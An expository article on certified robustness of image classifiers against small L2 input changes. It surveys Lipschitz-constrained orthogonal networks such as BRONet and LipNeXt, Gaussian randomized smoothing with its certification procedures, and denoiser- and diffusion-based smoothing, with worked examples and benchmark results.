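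Leino and colleagues gave their networks an extra output meaning "cannot certify". Its score is the highest that any rival class could reach, relative to the predicted class, after the input changes by a distance ε. If the predicted class still has the top score, the prediction is certified. Training uses the ordinary classification loss and treats the extra output as a wrong answer, which penalises unnecessary steepness. On MNIST at a radius of 1.58, this approach certified 63% of the images, against 44.5% for the large network that Wong and colleagues trained in 2018. Leino and colleagues estimated the spectral norms by the power method, which repeatedly applies a layer to a vector until the direction of greatest stretching dominates. Brau and colleagues warn that this method approaches the norm from below, so stopping too early makes the certified distances too large.

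### Layers that preserve length

Dividing a layer's weights by their spectral norm sets the layer's Lipschitz constant to 1. But only changes in the direction that the layer stretched most keep their full size, and changes in other directions may shrink at every layer. In a deep network, the scores may then respond so weakly to the input that the margins are tiny. The gradients used in training shrink in the same way.

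An orthogonal matrix avoids this by preserving the length of every vector, as a rotation or reflection does. In a stack of orthogonal layers, the product of the layers' sensitivity bounds is 1, and no layer is more sensitive in one direction than in another, so the mismatch in f cannot arise. The activation functions between the layers must also preserve length. A ReLU turns (−2, 3) into (0, 3) and discards any small change to the first entry. MaxMin, a common replacement, sorts each pair and returns (3, −2), which has the same length as the input. Brau and colleagues describe the ideal case, in which a smooth two-class score has a slope of exactly 1 around the boundary. Near the boundary, the absolute value of that score equals the distance to it, so the certificate is exact.

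Training normally changes the weights freely, so the difficulty is to keep them orthogonal. An early method, Parseval networks, added a penalty for departing from orthogonality, but a penalty only brings the weights close to it. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, instead computed an orthogonal matrix from a free one. They took any square matrix B, subtracted its transpose to get A = B − Bᵀ, and used

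Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

as the layer's weights, where I is the identity matrix. If A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), for example, Q has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a rotation by 90 degrees. Training adjusts B without restrictions, and Q is always orthogonal.

Image classifiers mostly use convolutions, which slide a small filter over the image and combine neighbouring pixels across many channels. Making the filter orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. Trockman and Kolter therefore applied a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate small matrix for each frequency. They then made each of these matrices orthogonal. For an image n pixels wide and high with c channels, this requires inverting n² matrices of size c by c, which takes far more computation than an ordinary convolution.

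Singla and Feizi's skew-orthogonal convolutions, also from 2021, use the matrix exponential instead:

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

This is orthogonal for the same kind of A, but in practice the series must be cut off after finitely many terms, and each term adds a convolution whenever the network runs. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, note that such approximations can push a layer's constant above 1, in which case a certificate calculated with L = 1 may be false. Even an exactly orthogonal design is subject to rounding errors when it runs on a computer. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, adds a separate allowance for these errors.

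Lai and colleagues built their own network, BRONet, from reflections:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Here V is an unconstrained matrix with fewer columns than rows. W flips the sign of the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so the vector's length stays the same. Computing W requires no truncated series, and the matrix to invert is only as wide as V.

They also changed the loss, because a network with a small Lipschitz constant has limited capacity and cannot produce large margins for every image. Their logit annealing loss gradually reduces the reward for enlarging margins that are already large, which leaves more capacity for the other images. On ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, the new loss raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6%. Length-preserving pooling then raised it to 37.1%, and the reflection layers to 37.6%.

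The choice of layer seems to matter little. When Lai and colleagues trained networks of the same general design with seven types of layer on CIFAR-10 and extra data, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Ordinary convolutions with a penalty on their Lipschitz constants reached 78.1%. Some of the orthogonal layers used so much memory that their networks had to be shallower, so the comparison also reflects memory use.

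### How LipNeXt reached two billion parameters

Most of these networks had fewer than 100 million parameters, and making them larger had brought little improvement. Transformers scale better, but their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so their slope grows without limit as the input grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses neither attention nor convolutions.

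LipNeXt trains each orthogonal matrix directly instead of computing it from an unconstrained one. Training starts with an orthogonal matrix X and keeps it orthogonal at every step. An ordinary gradient step would add a correction to X that breaks its orthogonality, so Hu and colleagues remove the part of the gradient that would do this, convert the rest into a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, and update X to X exp(A). Since exp(A) is a rotation, the new matrix is also orthogonal.

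Calculating exp(A) exactly is slow, but A is small because large networks learn in small steps. For the smallest updates, I + A + A²/2 is accurate enough. In two dimensions, this approximation of a rotation by a small angle θ multiplies lengths by about 1 + θ⁴/8, an error of about one part in ten million when θ is 0.03 radians. Larger updates use one or two more terms, or the exact exponential if necessary.

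These errors still accumulate over many steps, so Hu and colleagues replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data. They also adapt a method from the optimiser Lookahead, regularly returning to an earlier matrix and applying only half of the combined updates made since. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3% without the orthogonal replacement, and to 72.4% without Lookahead.

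LipNeXt also needs a way to combine information from different parts of the image. Suppose a filter with two weights, p and q, is applied along a row of pixels that wraps around at the ends. A single pixel of brightness 1 becomes two pixels of brightness p and q, so preserving length requires p² + q² = 1. A uniform row becomes p + q times as bright, so (p + q)² must also be 1. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 2pq = 0, so one of the weights is 0 and the filter only shifts the row. Hu and colleagues extend this to two dimensions, showing that a single-channel filter of the usual small size preserves length only if it shifts the whole image and at most reverses its sign.

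They therefore replaced convolutions with shifts. Each block of the network performs these steps:

1. It adds a learned signal that marks each position in the image.
2. It mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place.
4. It undoes the mixing with Rᵀ and applies another orthogonal matrix.
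5. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

R differs from block to block, so the shifts affect different combinations of channels. Removing the shifts reduced certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel also reduced it, to 67.4%, perhaps because the network lost information about where features had been.

Shifts and ordinary matrix multiplications are fast on current graphics cards, even at low numerical precision. On eight H100 cards, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million.

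### Certified accuracy with larger networks and more data

With two billion parameters, LipNeXt classified 57.0% of ImageNet test images correctly and certified 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues trained a second network of the same size for a radius of 1, about seven times as large. This lowered clean accuracy by 16 percentage points, to 41.0%, and the network certified 22.4% of the images at the larger radius.

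At radius 1, the best earlier result in the comparison was 14.2%, from a network with only 51 million parameters, so much of the improvement may come from network size. At radius 36/255, BRONet had certified 37.6%, or 40.7% when trained with two million extra generated images. LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, but it beat the better BRONet result by only half a percentage point.

Generated images made a bigger difference on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at three L2 radii. It includes the almost-orthogonal layers of Prach and Lampert, which rescale the weights to keep the Lipschitz constant at or below 1.

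| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley layers | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| Skew-orthogonal layers | 27 million | No | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| Almost-orthogonal layers | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
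| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Wong and colleagues reached 52.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 in 2018. Training BRONet with four million generated images raised its certified accuracy by 7.7 points at that radius and by 12 points at 108/255. Increasing network size helped less consistently. Without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters improved clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255 but lowered certified accuracy at both larger radii. Even larger networks gained clean accuracy but lost certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, doubling the network from 256 to 512 million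 parameters raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and certified accuracy at 108/255 by 0.9 points.

Among the networks trained without generated images, the almost-orthogonal network had the highest certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 108/255, but it had the lowest clean accuracy of all the networks compared. Such comparisons depend partly on which radius the designers trained each network for.

Hu and colleagues also tested scaling on 400 of ImageNet's classes at radius 1. They kept LipNeXt at 32 layers and made each layer four times as wide, giving it about 16 times as many parameters. Certified accuracy rose steadily from 22.9% to 30.0%, and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. Extra depth stopped helping sooner. At a fixed width, going from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%, but 128 layers gave 26.8%. Among models with a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best.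 On the full dataset, doubling from one billion parameters to two billion, the largest size tested, added 0.9 points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255 and 1.3 at radius 1.

More training data also brings diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

### Detecting attacks with an ordinary network

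Designing a network around a Lipschitz limit doesn't work for classifiers that are already trained. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector. Like Wong and Kolter's detector, it rejects every input it cannot certify, so it catches every successful attack within a distance ε. Here, the rejected inputs are those with a margin of at most √2Lε.

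This guarantee is complete only if the value of L is valid, and the values that can be proved for ordinary networks are too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L near each input, but the estimate can be too low. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, their detectors rejected every successful attack tested within the limit, but only 62% to 82% of those attacks met the condition for a formal guarantee. At ε = 0.5, one detector also wrongly rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

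## How does adding random noise certify an L2 distance?

Random noise makes it possible to certify an L2 distance without knowing anything about a network's weights. The certificate applies to a new classifier built around the network. To classify an image x, this smoothed classifier makes many copies of x, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the original network (the base classifier) on every copy, and returns the label that comes up most often. In symbols,

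g(x) = the label c with the largest P(f(x + n) = c)

Here f is the base classifier and n is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each entry of the input.

An attacker who moves x moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If x moves by a quarter of σ, the old and new clouds overlap by 90%, however many pixels the image has. So no label's share of the copies can change by more than 10 percentage points, whatever the base classifier. If one label has 90% of the copies before the attack, it has at least 80% afterwards.

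### A guarantee borrowed from privacy research

Noise began as a heuristic defence without a proof, as *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) recounts. Lecuyer and colleagues found a proof in differential privacy, a framework for publishing statistics about a database without revealing any one person's record. A differentially private algorithm adds enough randomness that a small change to the database barely affects the distribution of its outputs. Formally, for any two databases d and d′ that differ by no more than a stated amount, and any set S of outputs,

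P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^β P(A(d′) ∈ S) + γ

Small β and γ mean strong privacy. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records, so d and d′ became two images within an L2 distance r of each other.

Their smoothed classifier averages the network's scores over the noise instead of counting labels. Since every score lies between 0 and 1, the inequality also holds for the averages. Suppose the top label has an average score of pA and its closest rival has pB. After an attack of size r, the top label still has at least (pA − γ)/e^β, and no rival has more than e^β pB + γ. The prediction therefore can't change if

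pA > e^(2β) pB + (1 + e^β)γ

For β up to 1, the privacy inequality holds at distance r if σ = (r/β)√(2 ln(1.25/γ)), a standard result about Gaussian noise. The certified radius is the largest r for which some choice of β and γ satisfies both conditions.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the best choice is roughly β = 0.94 and γ = 0.07, which certifies a radius of about 0.195. At that distance, the inequalities allow the top label's score to fall to 0.325 and the rival's to rise to 0.325. With only two labels this is impossible, because the scores must add up to 1. The top label's score can't fall below about 0.81 at that distance, so the certificate is far too cautious.

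γ doesn't make this certificate probabilistic, even though privacy researchers often describe it as a failure probability. The condition above already subtracts the largest effect γ could have. The only uncertainty comes from the average scores, which Lecuyer and colleagues estimated from random samples because nobody can compute them exactly for a large network.

Their system, PixelDP, can also add the noise inside the network. Any computation on the output of a differentially private algorithm remains differentially private, so the layers after the noise can be of any kind. The layers before it need a known Lipschitz constant, which is easy to obtain for a single layer. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues trained a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and added noise after its first layer. They placed it in front of Inception-v3, an existing classifier, and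 fine-tuned the combination.

Clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%, and the combined network had a certified accuracy of 59% against L2 changes smaller than 0.09. A noisier version had a clean accuracy of 57.7% and a certified accuracy of 40% at a distance of 0.2. Lecuyer and colleagues found that a certificate typically required 300 noisy runs, making each prediction about 42 times slower than a single run.

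### A better measure of how far the noise moves

Li and colleagues replaced the privacy inequality with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions P and Q and a chosen order α greater than 1, it is

D(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) ln E[(P/Q)^α]

with the average taken over outcomes drawn from Q. A higher order gives more weight to outcomes that are much likelier under P than under Q.

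They first worked out how far the label shares must move before the leading label can lose its place. The smallest sufficient move makes the two leading labels equal and rescales the others. If their original shares are p₁ and p₂, its divergence is

T = −ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2[(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α))/2]^(1/(1−α)))

The divergence between the noise distributions around the original and attacked inputs limits how far an attack can move the shares. Two Gaussian distributions whose centres are r apart have a divergence of αr²/(2σ²), and running the same classifier on samples from both cannot increase it. If αr²/(2σ²) is less than T, the leading label stays the same. Each α gives a valid radius, so one can try many values of α and keep the largest radius.

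For shares of 0.9 and 0.1 with σ = 0.5, the best order is about 1.45 and gives a radius of about 0.52, more than two and a half times the radius from differential privacy. In simulations by Li and colleagues, their bound was more than twice the differential privacy bound whenever the top two shares were far apart, which they describe as the most common case in practice.

They also trained the base classifier to give similar outputs on clean and noisy copies of the same image, which they call stability training. On CIFAR-10, this gave 80.5% clean accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255, compared with 61.2% and 52.0% for the single network of Wong and colleagues.

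### Why the worst base classifier is linear

Both of these proofs bound the damage from an attack without identifying the base classifier that the attack damages most. Cohen and colleagues considered all base classifiers that assign label A to a share pA of the noisy copies of x, and identified the one that assigns A to the smallest share after the attack.

A simplified case with four regions of input space shows how to find it:

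| Region | Share of original cloud | Share of moved cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 40% |

Suppose that the base classifier assigns label A to regions that make up 70% of the original cloud. A has 80% of the moved cloud if those regions are 1, 3 and 4, but only 30% if they are 1 and 2. The worst case for A always comes from taking regions in order of the ratio of the moved cloud's density to the original's, lowest first, until they make up the required share of the original cloud. Any other selection includes a region with a higher ratio in place of one with a lower ratio, and swapping them would reduce A's share of the moved cloud.

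The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), which gives the best statistical test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the least robust model as one that assigns the label to noisy inputs that are likely to be sampled around the original input but unlikely around the perturbed one.

For Gaussian noise, let t be how far a noisy copy lies from x in the direction of the attack. If the attack has length r, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original is

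exp((2rt − r²)/(2σ²))

This ratio rises with t and depends on nothing else about the noisy copy. The worst base classifier therefore assigns label A wherever t is below some threshold and another label everywhere else. This classifier is linear, with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the attack.

The threshold follows from A's share. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a Gaussian value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of this function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Since t has a standard deviation of σ, label A has a share pA of the original cloud if the threshold is at σΦ⁻¹(pA). The attack moves the cloud's centre towards this boundary by r, which reduces A's share to

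Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)

With two labels, A keeps its majority as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). For σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, compared with 0.52 and 0.195 from the earlier bounds.

With more labels, a rival may overtake A before A's share falls to half. The same argument shows that a rival with share pB gains most if it occupies everything beyond a second flat boundary, parallel to the first and further out. Its share then grows to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Label A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ, and solving for r gives the certified radius:

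R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

If pA = 0.9 and one other class has the remaining 0.1, the radius is again 0.64. If no other class has more than 0.05, the radius rises to 0.73. The formula also holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB. These bounds are needed because neither probability can be computed exactly for a deep network.

### Tight for the probabilities, loose for the network

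Cohen and colleagues proved that no one can certify a larger radius using only pA and pB. For any change longer than R, there is a base classifier, the linear one from the proof, that has exactly these shares at x and whose smoothed version gives a different answer after the change. The changes that Gaussian smoothing can certify as safe from pA and pB alone therefore form exactly an L2 ball.

If the base classifier is linear, the certificate equals the true distance. For example, the input (3, 4) lies at distance 4 from the boundary of the classifier with score 3a + 4b − 5. With σ = 2, this classifier labels Φ(4/2), or 97.7%, of the noisy copies "plus", and the formula converts this share back into a distance of 2 × 2 = 4. Smoothing does not change a two-class linear classifier's predictions, because more than half of the noise distribution around an input lies on the same side of the boundary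 as the input.

For other base classifiers, the true distance can be much larger than R. Suppose an input is a single number, σ is 1, and the base classifier returns "minus" between −0.6 and 0.6 and "plus" everywhere else. At x = 0, about 54.9% of the noisy copies fall outside the interval, so the smoothed classifier returns "plus" and the formula gives a certified radius of only 0.12. But the interval contains the largest share of noisy copies when x is at its centre, so moving x in either direction increases the majority for "plus". The smoothed classifier therefore returns "plus" for every input, and the true distance to its decision boundary is infinite. Cohen and colleagues used this construction to show that the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero even when the prediction never changes.

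A linear classifier with a boundary only 0.12 from x could also produce the 54.9% share, so the certificate has to allow for that possibility even though the "minus" region actually surrounds x. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) therefore proposes keeping the smoothed classifier's original noise but also measuring how the base classifier responds to noise of other sizes. A generalised version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma then gives the worst classifier consistent with all the measurements. In the example, narrower noise would show that "minus" dominates close to x, which rules out the linear classifier. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) likewise describes the standard radius as the tightest one available from the prediction probability under the smoothing noise alone.

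To test how loose the bound was for a real network, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, using images that it classified correctly and could certify. The attack changed the prediction for 17% of the images at 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% at twice the radius, so more than half of the images lay within twice their certified radius of the decision boundary. The remaining images may have been more robust, or the attack may have been too weak.

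The attack is somewhat suspect because it looked for a change that raised the base classifier's average loss over the noisy copies. Salman and colleagues pointed out that the smoothed classifier's answer depends on the average probability of each label, so an attack should instead lower the average probability of the correct label. They found the difference between these similar-looking objectives crucial in practice.

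### The same radius from a Lipschitz constant

Salman and colleagues also gave a shorter proof that connects smoothing to Lipschitz certificates. Let p(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that receive a given label. They showed that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier. An attack of length r can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(pA) and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most r/σ each. This shrinks the gap between them by at most 2r/σ, so closing it takes an attack of length at least (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), which is the radius R again.

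The proof compares all base classifiers that give a label the same share p to find the one whose share changes fastest as x moves. This is again a linear classifier, and its share changes at a rate of φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the share divides this rate by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which leaves 1/σ at every p.

Applying Φ⁻¹ makes a large difference when the vote is lopsided. A label's share changes slowly when it is close to 1, because the worst-case classifier's boundary then lies far out in the thin tail of the noise. An ordinary Lipschitz bound on p uses the same maximum slope everywhere. The one Salman and colleagues prove for comparison certifies a radius of at most about 0.63σ, even if every noisy copy receives the same label. With Φ⁻¹, the radius grows without limit as pA approaches 1.

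An orthogonal network has a small Lipschitz constant because its designers restrict its weights. Smoothing instead uses noise to produce a function with a known Lipschitz constant, so it works with any architecture. But this function averages the classifier's output over infinitely many noisy inputs, so its value has to be estimated.

### Estimating the probabilities

Cohen and colleagues wrote a procedure called CERTIFY, which takes an image and returns either a label with a certified radius or no answer:

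1. It runs the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and picks the most frequent label.
2. It runs the base classifier on 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how often that label appears.
3. It calculates a lower bound on the label's true share, using a standard method (the Clopper–Pearson interval) that gives too high a bound at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, it returns the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise it abstains.

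CERTIFY must choose the label from one sample and estimate its share from another. A label may lead in a sample partly by luck, so an estimate from the same sample would tend to be too high. If CERTIFY chooses the wrong label from the first 100 copies, that label's share of the larger sample will normally be below one half, and CERTIFY will abstain.

CERTIFY sets pB to 1 minus the lower bound on pA, as if a single runner-up got all the votes that the top label didn't. Cohen and colleagues found that this shrinks the certified radius only slightly, because most of the remaining votes usually do go to one runner-up. But it prevents CERTIFY from certifying a label with less than half of the votes. With σ = 0.5, exact shares of 45% for the top label and 10% for the runner-up would justify a radius of 0.29, yet CERTIFY would abstain.

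Suppose σ = 0.5 and the chosen label receives 99,000 of the 100,000 votes. If its true share were known to be 99%, the radius would be 1.16. The lower bound is about 98.9%, which gives a radius of about 1.15, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius only slightly. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the lower bound would be about 97.6% and the radius about 0.99.

Increasing the certified radius takes many more samples when the vote is nearly unanimous. If a label's true share is p, the chance that it receives all n votes is pⁿ. After a unanimous vote, the lower bound on p is the value that makes this chance 0.1%, which is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 votes, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ, or about 1.9 when σ = 0.5. No image can get a larger certified radius from that many votes, even if the base classifier returns the same label for every possible input. A radius of 4σ would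 take about 220,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ would take about 24 million.

For everyday use, Cohen and colleagues wrote a faster procedure, PREDICT, which returns a label without a radius. It counts the votes over fewer noisy copies and returns the top label if its lead over the runner-up is too large to attribute to chance. Otherwise it abstains. They capped at 0.1% the chance that it returns a label other than the smoothed classifier's true answer. With 100 votes split between two labels, the top label needs at least 67 to be returned.

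On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the number of votes had only a small effect on PREDICT's accuracy:

| Noisy copies | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

With 100 copies, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per prediction and abstained mostly on images that the smoothed classifier would have got wrong anyway.

### How an attacker can force an abstention

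A certificate guarantees which label gets the most votes in the long run, but it doesn't guarantee a wide margin, and an attacker can exploit this without leaving the certified radius.

In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64. An attacker who moves the image by 0.6 towards a flat decision boundary reduces the top label's share to about 53%. The smoothed classifier's true answer is unchanged because the move is within the certified radius. But PREDICT with 100 copies needs at least 67 votes for one label, so it would abstain more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 copies, it would almost always return the right label. The attacker could then move the image even closer to the edge of the certified region, where the shares approach 50% each and no fixed number of copies is enough.

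Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top label keeps a stated lead. A share of at least 80% is enough for PREDICT to answer almost every time with 100 copies. Their worst-case formula guarantees that share only if the attack is no longer than σ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.8)), or 0.22, about a third of the original radius. Whether the smaller radius is worthwhile depends on what happens after an abstention. Abstaining may do little harm if a person then checks the image, but it could be serious for a system that has to act at once.

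Lecuyer and colleagues note that an attacker can also exploit random sampling, increasing the chance of a false certificate by submitting the same image many times or by gaining control of the source of randomness.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in 2019

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier recognises noisy images, which ordinary training doesn't prepare it to do. In an image with 150,528 values, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical L2 length of about 97, so the noisy copies are far from the training images. Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the training images, as Lecuyer and colleagues had done. Using the same σ for training and smoothing worked best, and training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much.

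The ImageNet experiments used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. The table gives the best certified accuracy at each radius, with the noise level and clean accuracy of the classifier that achieved it.

| L2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

(The summary table in the paper lists σ = 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 57% for radius 2. This must be a mistake, because the cap at that noise level is 1.9, and the paper's full results show 19% for σ = 1.)

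More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the image. At a radius of 0.5, the classifier with σ = 1 certified 38% of the images, 11 percentage points fewer than the one with σ = 0.25. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 29% at a radius of 1.5 but zero at 2, which is above the cap for a unanimous vote.

Each certificate took 110 seconds, so Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 images. The full set of 50,000 would have taken about 64 days. With a sample of 500, a figure of 49% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The correction Cohen and colleagues derived for false certificates has a smaller effect, lowering 49% to about 48%.

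Higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. Suppose that averaging each two-by-two block of pixels in a larger image gives a smaller one. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the larger image can take noise with twice the standard deviation and still be as recognisable after averaging. Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that a smoothed classifier for the smaller image can be turned into one for the larger image with the same predictions and twice the certified radius. However, changing every pixel by a given amount also produces twice the L2 distance in the larger image, so the doubled radius covers the same change in brightness per pixel.

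On CIFAR-10, where deterministic methods were still competitive, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the strongest of them, the convex relaxation method of Wong and colleagues. They took the largest model Wong and colleagues had released, a small residual network, in three versions trained for different radii. They smoothed two base classifiers, one with the same architecture and one with a larger residual network. The larger one had higher certified accuracy than all three versions at every radius. The smaller one did too, except at the smallest radii, so network size doesn't fully explain the advantage.

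Cohen and colleagues attribute the rest to training. Wong and colleagues had reported that their method often regularised networks so strongly that many weights became zero. Such networks are easier to verify but can represent fewer functions. A base classifier for smoothing has no such restriction, because the proof does not depend on its internal structure.

With a 110-layer base classifier and σ = 0.25, smoothing had a clean accuracy of 77% on CIFAR-10 and certified 61% of the test images at a radius of 0.25. Unlike the certificates of Wong and colleagues, these were probabilistic, and each took 100,100 runs of the network, or about 15 seconds.

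Larger radii also left more images without any certificate. Salman and colleagues found that, among Cohen and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 classifiers, CERTIFY abstained on 8.0% of the images for the one that did best at a radius of 0.25, and on 29.5% for the one that did best at a radius of 1. For Salman and colleagues' own classifiers, which they trained on attacks against the smoothed classifier, these rates fell to 1.7% and 5.8%.

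## How much L2 robustness can be certified now, and what does it cost?

In 2019, Gaussian smoothing could certify 37% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 1. Versions that use a diffusion model to clean up the noisy copies of each image now certify more than half. The improvement comes from the base classifier, which now labels a larger share of the noisy copies correctly. The formula for the radius has not changed.

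### Training on attacks against the smoothed classifier

Salman and colleagues (2019) adapted adversarial training to smoothing. They changed each training image, within a fixed L2 limit, to lower the average probability that the base classifier gave the correct label over a few noisy copies. They then trained the classifier on noisy copies of the changed image.

At a radius of 3, this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 12% to 20%, while clean accuracy fell from 44% to 40%. Later methods added less. Some trained the base classifier to enlarge the certified radius directly, and others combined several networks. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) collected their results. At a radius of 0.5, the best reached 57% certified accuracy, one point more than Salman and colleagues had in 2019.

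### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

All of these methods train a classifier specially for noisy images, because an ordinary one is almost useless for smoothing. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured a certified accuracy of 4% at a radius of 0.5 for a standard ResNet-50. They then put a denoiser in front of the unchanged classifier. The denoiser is a second network that tries to recover the clean image from each noisy copy.

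The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so it also holds for a denoiser followed by a classifier. If the denoiser works badly, the certified radius shrinks, but the certificate is still valid. Earlier defences used denoisers to try to remove the attacker's changes, and attackers soon broke those defences. Here the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender adds from a known distribution.

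On CIFAR-10, denoisers worked better when trained to preserve the label the classifier gave the clean image than when trained to reproduce its pixels. Training to preserve labels requires gradients from the classifier, which customers of commercial image-recognition services don't have. Salman, Sun and colleagues therefore trained denoisers on substitute classifiers and used them with services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

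On ImageNet, the denoiser raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%, or to 31% without access to the classifier's gradients. This was well below the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reached by training on noisy images. Certified accuracy fell to 14% at a radius of 1. Each noise level needed its own denoiser.

### Matching a diffusion model to the noise

Carlini and colleagues replaced the specially trained denoiser with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. During training, a diffusion model receives a mixture of a clean image x and Gaussian noise n with a standard deviation of 1,

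x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · n

and learns to recover x. The timestep t sets the mixture. At early timesteps α_t is close to 1 and the image is almost clean, and at late ones α_t is close to 0 and little but noise remains.

Smoothing produces x + σn, which is not quite the same mixture because the image keeps its full strength. Multiplying by √α_t gives √α_t · x + √α_t · σn. The noise now has the right strength if √α_t · σ = √(1 − α_t), or

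σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t

which means that α_t = 1/(1 + σ²). To denoise a copy, one finds the timestep with this value of α_t, multiplies the copy by √α_t, and runs the diffusion model on it.

Diffusion models usually store pixels on a scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide as the 0 to 1 scale used for certified radii. Noise with σ = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale therefore becomes σ = 0.5 for the diffusion model, and α_t is 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. A radius computed on the −1 to 1 scale has to be halved to convert it back.

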